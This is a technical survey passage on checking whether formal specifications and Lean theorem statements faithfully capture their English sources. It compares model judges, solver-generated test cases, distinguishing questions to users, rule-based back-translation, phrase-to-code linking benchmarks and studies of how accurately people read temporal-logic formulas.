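Choosing a judge from a different model family takes little effort and removes some bias, but most of the overlap in errors remains. In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on errors by only 2.2 percentage points, after accounting for accuracy. On HuggingFace, the increase was 6.6 points, and sharing an architecture added another 7.6. Even models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

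Changing the prompt adds even less variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. A prompt that supplies missing information might help more, so Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions that each formalization used. Of 16 faithful formalizations that their test had rejected, GPT-5.2 accepted the same eight with or without the definitions. They tried this only on rejected formalizations, so the experiment doesn't show whether definitions would help a judge catch an error like the one with `HasSum`.

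Formalizing the text in different formal languages should help with library traps, because a misleading definition in Mathlib may not exist in Isabelle. It doesn't help if the model misreads the English, because that happens before the model chooses any formal symbols. It also makes comparison harder, since someone must translate one formalization into the other's language before a prover can test whether they are equivalent, and that translation may introduce errors.

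*A person* has learned differently from a language model, and may have written the requirement. But people also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 27 programs showed, and a reviewer who doesn't know that `HasSum` implies absolute convergence is no more likely than the judge to catch an error that depends on it. Asking people what they meant is more useful than asking them to check a library definition they have never seen.

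A check that relies on proof can make different errors from one that relies on reading. *ProofPatch* compared a model acting as judge with evidence from Lean's kernel, which can confirm a proof that a statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other. On 143 graduate-level statements, the judge flagged 78 as unfaithful, 40 of them correctly, while the kernel evidence flagged eight, seven of them correctly. Proof found far fewer of the errors, but its warnings were much more reliable.

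## Testing the formalization on cases a solver finds

Proof-based tests, like those in *ProofPatch*, don't use the source text. A solver can run them on contracts as well as theorems, looking for contradictions or trivial ways to satisfy a statement. They catch candidate C but usually miss candidate A. To catch A, someone has to look at a particular result and decide whether it is acceptable.

### Tests that ignore the source text

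To test a contract for contradictions, a solver first looks for an input that satisfies the precondition. If there is none, every program meets the contract, as happened to some of the students who verified sorting algorithms. The solver then fixes an input and looks for a result that satisfies the postcondition. Candidate C requires the result for the list [1] to be both 1 and greater than 1, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the candidate fails. Amster and colleagues ran a similar test on the harmless edits in their Dafny benchmark. They dropped an edited contract if Dafny could prove its postcondition false, because two impossible contracts are trivially equivalent.

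Definitions can be impossible to satisfy too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, run by Google DeepMind with outside contributors. One definition in the collection was meant for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and it required the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

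Engineers who verify hardware by model checking, an exhaustive search through a design's possible states, have long looked for properties that hold vacuously. For example, "every request is eventually granted" holds in a design that never makes a request. A common test replaces part of the property, here the grant, with something impossible. If the property still holds, the grant did not affect the result.

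These tests find statements that are impossible or empty. Specifications that are merely too weak need a different test, which they fail if a trivial program satisfies them, such as one that returns 0, an empty list or its input unchanged. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the sorting specification that omits the permutation condition, and a method that returns zero satisfies one of the weakened contracts in Amster and colleagues' benchmark. Candidate A passes, because no fixed number is at least as large as every element of every list. It would fail in a language with 64-bit integers, where a program could always return the largest integer.

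A program can also look for weak contracts by examining their form. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model write C programs with contracts, and a verifier proved that 298 of the programs met their contracts. Fixed rules then screened out contracts whose clauses covered only properties such as memory safety or the range of the result, and a model compared the remaining contracts with the requirement. Together, these steps rejected 51 of the 298, including 17 whose contracts contained nothing specific to the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions to the generator with generic ones, the share of verified contracts with nothing specific to the task rose from 6% to 28%.

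Wang and colleagues accept a contract if at least one clause relates an output to a stated condition on the input and no clause contradicts the requirement. Candidate A passes this screen, but passing shows only that a contract has some relevant content.

### A hard graph problem with an easy answer

A prover can also try to prove both a formalization and its negation. If it refutes the formalization of a known theorem, the translation is wrong. For an open problem, nobody knows which answer to expect, but a very short proof in either direction is suspicious. *Formal Conjectures* contains 1,642 open problems among its 7,559 statements, and its maintainers regularly run provers on them. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misstated problems.

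One of these was a draft formalization of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 918 on a website that collects his problems. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices share a colour. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for increasing sizes of infinity. The question is whether a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ can exist if every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₀. In the draft, the subgraphs kept all the edges between their vertices, and their chromatic number had to be exactly ℵ₀.

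AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution. A short argument shows why the answer to the draft question is no. If such a graph existed, any ℵ₁ of its vertices could be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Since there are more vertices than colours, at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ vertices. No two of those vertices are joined, so the subgraph they form needs only one colour, but the draft required every subgraph of that size to need ℵ₀. The intended condition was that the chromatic number is *at most* ℵ₀, and this argument does not apply to that condition.

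The wrong condition came from the literature. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős leaves it out, as the website did. The draft agreed with a published version of the problem on this point, so a judge comparing the two would have had no reason to object. AlphaProof did not compare the texts, but its solution was easy enough to reveal the mistake in the source.

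A prover can also settle a question that is reasonable but may not be the intended one. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, had proved a version of another Erdős problem. The website's statement of the problem was vague, so nobody could be sure that this was the version Erdős meant. Aristotle produced a further formal proof two days later, after which the problem counted as fully resolved. Someone had to work out what the question was, which no test of the formal statement could have determined.

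Mistakes like these are common enough to matter. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misstated formalizations. They attribute 252 to translation, 23 to unstated conventions in the source and 16 to errors in the source. *h1* (2026) reports a prover's solutions to eight targets from the collection and notes that two of the statements needed repair before the prover tackled them. One was about a property of a graph instead of the same property of its complement.

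However, provers miss many errors. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements (50 solved research problems and 50 supporting facts) that found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four of these were impossible to prove as stated, yet AlphaProof refuted none of the 100 statements in ten runs. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. So even a much stronger prover could probably expose no more than six of the 14 through a refutation or a suspiciously easy proof.

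A proof can sometimes show that a flaw in the formal statement is harmless. The formalization of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it and so also proved the statement without it.

### Asking whether one result is acceptable

If several candidates remain after the tests above, a solver can look for a case on which they disagree. For candidates A and B, it might return the list [1] with result 2, which A accepts and B rejects. The checker then only has to decide whether 2 is an acceptable answer to "return the largest element of [1]".

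| Case | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List [1], result 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects | unacceptable |
| List [1], result 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects | acceptable |

The first label eliminates candidate A and the second eliminates candidate C, leaving B. The labeler did not need to know Dafny or quantifiers, or notice that a condition was missing.

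Labelling is likely to be easier than writing, because a formalization has to be right about every list and every result, including lists with repeated elements or negative numbers, while a label concerns only one list and one result. The pharmacist from earlier may be unable to write a rule for the pump, but she can say whether the pump should refuse a particular dose for a particular patient. The small experiment by Acar and Goldweber gives some support for this, since their language model judged specific differences between security rules more reliably than whole rules.

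Cases can also reveal errors caused by misleading library definitions. The earlier formalization used `HasSum`, which covers only series that converge absolutely, so it excludes 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges, but not absolutely. A mathematician who has never seen that definition can still say whether a theorem about convergent series should apply to this one, and her answer would expose the error.

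Some cases are harder to label because the source text doesn't settle them. If a requirement doesn't mention empty lists, the person labelling an empty list is deciding what the requirement will mean, which is useful if the requirement is hers. A weak model can only guess, and its guess looks the same as a label that the text supports.

A well-chosen case can eliminate many candidates at once. If ten candidates all differ in meaning and each case splits the remaining ones as evenly as possible, four labels are enough to isolate one. If each label removes only one candidate, it takes nine. But one wrong label permanently eliminates the faithful candidate. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in four labels is about 19%.

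The method can't detect an error that all the candidates share. Ten copies of candidate A accept the same results, so no case distinguishes them and there is no question to ask. The `HasSum` question would not have come up if every sample had used `HasSum`.

A solver can sometimes find a useful case with only one formalization, for instance by looking for an input with two permitted results. It would find that candidate A permits both 1 and 2 for the list [1], and anyone who knows that a list has only one largest number would see the problem. This works for tasks with a single correct answer, but if several answers are correct, the reader still has to judge each one.

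### From five candidates to one question

Monty, Liu and colleagues' tool for Java methods, combines tests on generated inputs with back-translation and a question to the user. A model first writes five candidate assertions for a requirement, and Monty discards any that do not compile. It then runs the method on many automatically generated inputs (fuzz testing) and records whether evaluating the assertion causes a crash and whether the assertion holds.

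Each candidate also gets a conformance score between −1 and 1, averaged over eight attempts by a judge to match the clauses of its back-translation with those of the requirement. Monty drops candidates that score below 0.6. From the rest, it keeps the highest-scoring candidate that passed the fuzz tests and the highest-scoring one that failed. If both exist, it looks for an input on which they differ and has the user choose the intended behaviour.

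Monty keeps a candidate assertion that fails, because the fault may lie in the code. A faithful assertion should fail on a method that contains a bug. A tool that kept only assertions consistent with the code would reject the faithful assertion and keep one that misses the bug.

In the list-insertion example, one candidate did not compile because it had an extra parenthesis. Another wrongly excluded insertion at the end of the list, and its conformance score of 0.525 was too low. A third had a perfect score but crashed on null elements in the fuzz tests, an error that was not apparent from the English description. Monty then asked its user about the null case and used the answer to select a candidate that handled null correctly.

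In these experiments, a program took the user's place and evaluated the reference assertion on the case. The table gives the results for two models and four sets of requirements. Precision is the share of Monty's returned assertions that were equivalent to the reference. Recall is the share of tasks on which Monty returned a correct assertion, counting only tasks with at least one correct candidate.

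| Requirements | Model | First attempt correct | Monty's precision | Monty's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (416) | gpt-oss-120B | 85.3% | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| Main set (416) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Faulty code (20) | gpt-oss-120B | 60.0% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| Faulty code (20) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| Faulty requirements (66) | gpt-oss-120B | 54.5% | 61.3% | 82.6% |
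| Faulty requirements (66) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Written by a person (39) | gpt-oss-120B | 74.4% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| Written by a person (39) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

Qwen2.5-Coder's precision on the main set rose by almost 17 percentage points, but Monty returned a correct assertion for only three more tasks than the model's first attempt. Most of the improvement came from returning no answer for about 70 of the 416 tasks, which is worthwhile for someone who relies on the accepted formalizations. The main set may overstate the tool's performance because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its requirements from the reference assertions. However, the results also improved on the 39 requirements that a person wrote.

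Both models did badly on the faulty requirements, which describe behaviour that the code does not and should not have. For 47 of the 66 faulty requirements, none of Qwen2.5-Coder's five candidates was correct, so Monty had no correct candidate to select. Liu and colleagues think the models are biased towards assertions that look valid. *LeanSide* had the same trouble with students' mistakes.

The question to the user hardly contributed. Across both models and all 541 requirements, it arose only 31 times with a correct candidate among the two finalists, and Monty chose correctly in 26 of those. A user who knows the reference assertion should always choose correctly if the case separates the finalists, so the five mistakes presumably come from how the tool found or evaluated its cases. The experiment shows that filtering works, but provides almost no evidence about distinguishing cases and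 none about how well people label them.

### Cases written to break programs

Sets of programming problems often come with test cases, which can be used to check a specification in place of the reader. *FormalizeWithTest*, a small proof of concept, puts each test's inputs and output into a Lean specification. For a task that adds two integers, one test has inputs 2 and 3 and output 5. Lean's automatic proof methods then try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test. Of 17 specifications by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten passed all their tests, one failed, and the proof methods could not settle the other six.

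Tests like these use only correct outputs, so they would catch candidate C, which rejects everything. They would miss candidate A, which accepts every correct output but also many wrong ones. To catch A, a test needs a wrong output that the specification should reject.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with both kinds of test. Models have to write specifications in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. The researchers illustrate the benchmark's four kinds of test with a simple search task: given a sorted list, return the first position of a number, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

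| What the specification should do | Example | Error that the example catches |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Forbidding repeated numbers |
| Reject an invalid input | List 3, 2, 3 | Forgetting that the list must be sorted |
| Accept a correct output | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Having no answer for absent numbers |
| Reject a wrong output | Position 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Allowing any position, not just the first |

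Many of the tests come from "hacks" on Codeforces, which are inputs that participants design to break a rival's program after it passes the official tests. If the site rules the input invalid, Agarwal and colleagues use it to test whether a specification rejects invalid inputs. If the input is valid and the program answers incorrectly, they use the answer as an output that a faithful specification should reject. Each problem has an average of 55 such wrong outputs. They come from programmers' real mistakes, which are often subtler than the errors a random generator would produce.

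A specification is a logical formula, so the benchmark cannot simply run it. Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts the test or that it rejects it. If it can prove neither, another program translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs that on the test. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to have the translation proved correct, because the proof can fail even when the code is good enough for testing. Anyone who relies on the results therefore has to trust the translator as well.

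The researchers also needed to convert the site's text files into typed values. A model wrote both the converter and a second program to turn the values back into text, and they accepted the pair only if it reproduced every file exactly. This round-trip check catches lost data, but it would miss an error where the converter swapped two fields and the second program swapped them back.

When the tests included only cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 76.6% of problems. Adding wrong outputs and invalid inputs, which a specification should reject, lowered its success rate to 57.8%. Nearly a quarter of the specifications that passed the first set of tests therefore accepted something they should have rejected. The success rate of the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 77.8%.

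When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had compiled but failed a test, a false acceptance rate of 25.7%. If 10% of specifications were unfaithful and the judge accepted those at the same rate, at least 2.8% of the specifications it accepted would be unfaithful. The labels are unusually reliable because a concrete case shows what is wrong with each of the 191. But the model was judging its own work, so it may have repeated its own misreadings, and a different judge might do better. The sample also excludes specifications whose errors the tests missed.

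GPT-5.3-Codex often solved problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such problems, each with a single correct output for every input, and found that the model had written a correct Python program for 153 of them. A correct program could supply correct outputs for testing the specification, but not the wrong outputs needed to catch a specification like candidate A.

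### Testing consequences instead of cases

A solver can test a contract on a list of numbers, but it can't test a theorem about all compact sets by checking every compact set. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh instead test the theorem's consequences, using *probes*, which are statements that should or should not follow from the source text. A model writes the probes in prose and predicts whether each one follows, and a model then formalizes them. Lean has 30 seconds per probe to determine whether the probe follows from the candidate formalization.

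In one example, the source text is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the formalization omits "closed". A probe about 1/x between 0 and 1 exposes the error, because that function is continuous on the open interval but not uniformly continuous. To target likely errors, the method alters the source text in fixed ways, such as dropping an assumption, and has a model write statements that follow from one version but not the other. The method accepts formalizations that match at least 93% of the weighted predictions, rejects those below 78% and sends the rest to a person.

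When 3% of faithful statements were wrongly flagged, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones in the paper's benchmark, while a model judge caught 63.3%. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful, about 1.2% of those the probes accept will be unfaithful.

The paper's subtitle promises "certifying semantic equivalence", which is a much stronger claim than a good detection rate. Its support is a theorem about the number of probes. If each random probe exposes a given error with probability at least α, then (1/α) ln(1/δ) probes expose it with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that Lean settles every probe. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that Lean runs out of time on about 7% of the probes that it could have settled, and they lower the guarantee for k probes to

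1 − δ − 0.07k.

The standard setting uses k = 32 probes, so 0.07k is 2.24. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of detection is then negative, so it guarantees nothing.

A deeper difficulty is that all provable statements are equivalent. The paper gives two formalizations of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. The faithful one states that some point x has a value at least as large as the value at every point y. The other reverses the order of the quantifiers and states that for every y there is some x with a value at least as large, which is trivially true because x can equal y. Both statements are provable, so each implies the other, and the trivial one counts as faithful under the paper's definition.

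The probes have the same problem, because an ideal prover could derive every consequence of a true theorem from any candidate. The method can detect a true but unfaithful statement only when Lean can prove a consequence within 30 seconds with the right theorem but not without it. That may work in practice, but a better prover would make the check worse.

One of the paper's case studies contains an error that the probes missed but a single concrete case exposes. The source text is "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the formalization replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. All the probes passed. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that leaves every provable consequence intact, but under the usual meaning of "kernel", the statement about monoids is false. A counterexample is the map that adds the two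 numbers in a pair of natural numbers. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1, so the map is not injective.

The detection rate was also measured on a benchmark that favours Mohammad and Sheikh's method, because they created its errors with the same kinds of alteration that they use to aim the probes. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, a check that statements are well formed caught 41.2% of the errors, but in the results that figure belongs to a check for provability, and the well-formedness check caught 11.4%. The abstract also gives the number of pairs as 2,183, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132.

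Better evidence comes from 384 formalizations that a model wrote and two experts labelled. The method's agreement with the experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model judge's agreement with the experts was 0.58, and the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.81. This suggests that probes are a useful filter. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should review first, but warn against using it to replace that review.

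### Infinite objects and untested cases

Cases work best when a person can picture the whole input. For Erdős problem 918, a distinguishing case would be a graph with ℵ₂ vertices, which is too large for a solver to print or a reader to inspect. *Formal Conjectures* therefore tests the definitions that such statements use. Contributors add small facts that should hold if a definition is right, and the collection has 2,144 of these, almost all proved. Testing that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients. But these tests are formal statements themselves, so someone has to write and read them. They also do little to check whether the theorem combines its definitions in the right order.

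Even for lists of integers, tests cover a tiny part of what a specification permits. Suppose a specification correctly rejects 55 wrong outputs drawn at random. We can then be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 5.3% of wrong outputs drawn in the same way. If that method never produces the kind of output that exposes the error, more tests drawn that way won't reveal it.

Candidate A, for example, wrongly accepts every number above the maximum, but tests can miss this. A natural way to generate wrong outputs for "return the largest element" is to pick some other number from the list. Candidate A rejects all of these because they are smaller than the largest element, and it accepts every correct output, so it could pass a million tests of this kind.

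Agarwal and colleagues found that adding tests exposed fewer and fewer new failures, and they take this as a sign that their tests catch most of the failures such tests can reveal. However, their hacks come from programmers' mistakes in code, and a model may make different mistakes in a specification. A low rate of accepted wrong outputs is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the specification allows even one wrong output, whether or not the tester thought of it, a verified program can return that output every time it runs.

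## Checkers whose workings people can read

A rule-based translator is weaker than even a small language model in most respects, but a person can read every rule it applies. When it makes a mistake, someone can find the rule responsible and correct it for every later case. A small language model, though also weak, is no easier to inspect than a large one.

### One rule for each construct

A language model that writes a back-translation may add a condition that the formalization lacks. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a program that writes back-translations with fixed rules instead. Informath takes a statement in Dedukti, a minimal logical language designed for exchanging mathematics between proof assistants, and converts it into a grammatical tree. Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars that several languages can share, then converts the tree into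 a sentence.

Each logical symbol has its own basic rule, and a *symbol table* supplies the words for everything else. The first three lines below follow Ranta's rules. The last two are entries a user might write for lists of integers.

| Formal expression | Words printed |
|---|---|
| and P Q | P and Q |
| forall T (i ⇒ P) | for all T i, P |
| exists T (i ⇒ P) | there exists a T i such that P |
| geq a b | a is greater than or equal to b |
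| entry i | the element at i |

Informath prints "and P Q" by building trees for P and Q, joining them with the grammar's function for "and", and turning the joined tree into words. For candidate A, these rules produce "for all positions i, m is greater than or equal to the element at i". Candidate B's sentence continues "and there exists a position i such that m is equal to the element at i". Candidate A contains no "exists", so no rule can print that second half, even if the method's name suggests it.

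Further rules shorten these stiff sentences, turning "For all numbers x, x is even or x is odd" into "every number is even or odd". Informath often produces thousands of variants of one statement and ranks them by length, depth and ambiguity. Every variant has to translate back to the original expression. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking, since it would only choose among sentences that already have the right meaning.

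The guarantee is weaker if a sentence has two meanings. When Ranta asked people about "every number is not even", some took it to mean that not all numbers are even and others that none are. Informath avoids printing sentences like this, but the rules cannot determine which sentences people will misread, so someone has to ask readers.

### Coverage, readability and the work of auditing

Informath can express anything that Dedukti can. It has about 200 grammar rules and a lexicon of 4,000 words, almost all with English versions. Its output on undergraduate material can read like a textbook, as in one example that ends "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." Ranta demonstrates readability with examples like this rather than by testing how well readers understand them.

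Separate software must first convert Lean to Dedukti. Such converters spell out many details that proof assistants normally leave implicit. In a case study on a homotopy type theory textbook, the code converted from Agda, another proof assistant, was so complicated that Ranta rewrote it in Dedukti by hand. Text produced from Lean is also less fluent than text produced from statements written directly in Dedukti. Isabelle is still under investigation.

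Ranta quotes a 2024 paper by Jiang, Li and Jamnik, which objects that rule-based systems produce rigid output, are hard to build, and have to be built separately for each formal language. Using Dedukti as a hub largely answers the last objection. Symbol tables make the systems easier to build, since a user who moves to a new area of mathematics usually has to write only a new table. Ranta regards fluency as a research problem and calls full coverage of ordinary mathematical language a distant goal.

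A mathematician can check a line of the symbol table without training, but the other parts are harder to audit. The 200 grammar rules expand into 87,000 simpler ones, and the conversions between Dedukti and the grammar are Haskell programs. Few users will read all of this, but the rules are the same for every statement, so a few specialists can audit them once for everyone. Language models can draft symbol tables, and Ranta argues that checking a limited set of entries is better than checking an unlimited stream of model output.

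### Definitions that the reader has to trust

Suppose a generator defines a property called `isLargest` with the content of candidate A, and then writes the formalization as "isLargest m x". The symbol table prints `isLargest` as "X is the largest element of Y", so the back-translation is "m is the largest element of x", which matches the source text. Every rule worked as intended, but the back-translation doesn't show that the definition is missing a condition.

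A symbol table connects a name to a phrase but does not show that the phrase matches the definition behind the name. Ranta says that people should check such entries against the formal code. An entry may also omit an argument. The entry for equality leaves out the type of the two things being compared, which makes the sentence more natural but would hide an error in that type.

The remedy is to print the definition as well. Informath can do this, and its output for divisibility defines "n is divisible by m" as "n = km for some natural number k". For `isLargest`, it would print candidate A's single condition, giving the reader another chance to notice what is missing. But definitions rest on other definitions, so the reader must either read them all or trust some of them, such as those in a widely used library. Even a correct library definition can mislead a reader who expects it to mean something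 else, as `HasSum` did.

Some newer tools make this reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it expresses in the research paper, with a link to its definition. It also marks anything the paper left implicit. The Lean code for one paper runs to about 26,000 lines, but the paper's author can confirm the assumptions one by one without reading the proofs. In *MechAlign* (2026), reviewers checked 201 theorems by following a dependency graph from each statement to the definitions that determine its meaning. They compared the theorems with the comments in the Lean files, which nobody had independently checked against the original manuscripts.

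Model judges need the definitions too. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives its judge the library definitions that a statement uses and tells it to read each name by its definition, "not by how its name sounds". The judge is also told to ignore missing content, which is assessed separately, so it could pass candidate A without making a mistake.

### Linking phrases to pieces of Lean

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, FaithAlign, requires a model to show its comparison in detail. The model receives the source text, the Lean statement, and the surrounding definitions and assumptions. It links each phrase of the source text to the Lean code that expresses it and labels the link faithful or unfaithful. If a phrase has no counterpart in the code, its link has one empty end. Such a link is unfaithful if the phrase states a required condition, like the one missing from candidate A.

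A fixed rule then makes the whole formalization count as unfaithful if any link is labeled unfaithful. A person can therefore trace the verdict to particular links, but cannot see the model's reasons for each label.

In Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. For one exercise, the reference Lean formalization in ProofNet, an expert-made benchmark, covered only the complex numbers until later reviewers corrected it. The exercise itself doesn't mention the real numbers, so a reader can catch the error only by comparing the Lean code with the definition of **F** earlier in the book.

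Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 items with 4,982 links, and 296 of the items are unfaithful. Feng and colleagues tested eight models, and GPT-6 Astra was best at finding defects.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the whole item, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items | 93.1% |
| F1 for locating and labelling defects | 47.8% |
| Found every defect, among all unfaithful items | 34.3% |
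| Found every defect, among items with two or more | 4.5% |

Astra's verdict was usually right because finding one defect is enough to reject an item, but its list of defects was usually incomplete. When an item had exactly two defects, Astra found only one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. A person who repairs the flagged error may therefore still have an unfaithful formalization.

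The main difficulty is finding the relevant phrases. Astra correctly labelled 82% of its links that matched an annotated defect, but it never linked 69% of the defects that involved context. Across all eight models, 94% of the defects in links from the Lean definitions went unlinked, even though the models were given those definitions.

Some of these failures come from strict scoring. If Astra covered three annotated links with one broad link, only one of the three counted as found. Even under a looser method that allowed broad links, Astra found every defect in only 39.2% of unfaithful items and in 9.8% of those with several defects.

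The links can also hide an assumption. A Lean version of Euclid's theorem about the base angles of isosceles triangles includes equilateral triangles. Whether it is faithful depends on whether "isosceles" means at least two equal sides or exactly two. Feng and colleagues withheld the information needed to choose between readings for 85 items, and Astra recognised only 28.2% of the time that the answer was undecidable. When they stated the intended reading, Astra judged both alternatives correctly for 96.9% of the same items. Without it, Astra usually picked one reading and didn't mention the choice.

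### Scores without reasons

Earlier automatic checks gave people even less to examine. Some used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and measured how close the lists were. Others used a language-inference model, like the one that measured drift in the Texas rules. Neither kind of score shows which clause caused a low value.

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *FormalAlign*, trained a model specifically to compare mathematics in prose with Lean. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and had it produce two numbers. The *certainty score* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each symbol of the formalization, having read the source text:

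certainty = exp((1/n) Σ log pⱼ).

The *similarity score* compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. FormalAlign averages the two scores and accepts the formalization if the result is above 0.7.

This average can hide a serious error. Suppose a formalization has 60 symbols, each with a probability of 0.9, so its certainty score is 0.90. If one symbol is wrong and has a probability of only 0.01, the certainty score falls to 0.83, and the final score falls by about 0.03 if the similarity score stays the same. A missing condition may also produce only one improbable symbol, at the point where the statement ends too early. Because certainty is based on the probabilities the model assigns, a common mistake can score higher than an unusual but faithful formalization.

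Lu and colleagues tested the scorer by making 21 altered versions of each correct formalization. On competition problems from miniF2F's test set, the scorer accepted 63% of the faithful statements, against 95% for GPT-4. The reported precision implies that it accepted about 1.5% of the altered ones, against 4.3% for GPT-4. A small specialised model can therefore be a stricter filter than a large general one, but it can also reject many faithful statements.

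However, the alterations are a poor guide to real errors. Lu and colleagues changed constants, exponents, equality signs and variable types, added variables, or substituted an unrelated statement. None of these methods removes a condition. In their example of an added variable, the new variable is never used, so the "misaligned" theorem means exactly the same as the original.

### How accurately people read formulas

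Someone still has to read the printed sentence or list of links. Most research on how well people read specifications is about *temporal logic*, which describes how things change over time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula can require that something always holds, eventually holds, holds in the next state, or holds until something else does.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had studied or used LTL. Participants translated short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive into English, and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

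| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

In each group, people made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them. This supports the hope that checking a formalization is easier than producing one, at least for short formulas and trained readers. But even researchers misread about one formula in seven.

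Many of the errors concerned "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually. Half of the students in 2021, and nine of the 11 in 2022, gave answers that allowed red to stay on forever. A translator that printed "red is on until green is on" would not correct this misunderstanding, because the English "until" leaves open whether green must ever come on. Greenman and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their explanation of the operator by stating that the second condition eventually holds. Students also misread an operator called `after`, and the results improved when the researchers renamed it `next_state`.

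The participants also judged whether particular sequences of states satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues identified misconceptions in 64 of the first student group's 513 answers, four of the researchers' 116 and 14 of the second student group's 99. These rates are lower than those for translation, though a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. People who label cases according to what they want don't need to read a formula, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds a method on this.

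### Does prose help?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) compared formulas with prose directly. Of their 62 participants, 49 had little or no familiarity with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, with constraints on the blue team's movements. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles numbers and time intervals, and shown as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet them.

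The average score was 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50%, since half of the specifications were valid. People did well on valid specifications, but they got those that allowed the blue team to lose wrong more often than right. They had a high false acceptance rate and were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

The format made no significant difference to the score. Familiarity with formal methods had a significant but modest correlation with it, at 0.28. The study was too small to rule out a benefit from prose, and its English was a symbol-by-symbol rendering rather than fluent text. Participants also had to work out what a set of constraints would permit, which is harder than comparing two descriptions, but a reader of candidate A must do the same.

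Someone who cannot read the formula has to rely on prose, but these results give little reason to think that prose helps her see what a specification allows. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims, and none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

### Where the opaque judgment remains

People can inspect how Informath's rules turn a formal statement into an English sentence, provided that someone has audited the symbol table and any converter from Lean, and that the definitions are printed too. They can also easily verify a solver's distinguishing case by putting its values into both formulas. No rule covers the next step, which is to decide whether "m is greater than or equal to every element" means "m is the largest element". A model answers that question from its weights instead of from readable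 rules. A person can explain and defend her answer, but the capture-the-flag results suggest that she will often accept a specification that permits the wrong outcome.

One way to avoid this comparison is to restrict the source text. Naproche and similar systems accept mathematics written in a *controlled language*, a subset of English with a formal grammar, and use fixed rules to translate it into logic. The translation needs no language model, and a reader can trace how each phrase became a formula.

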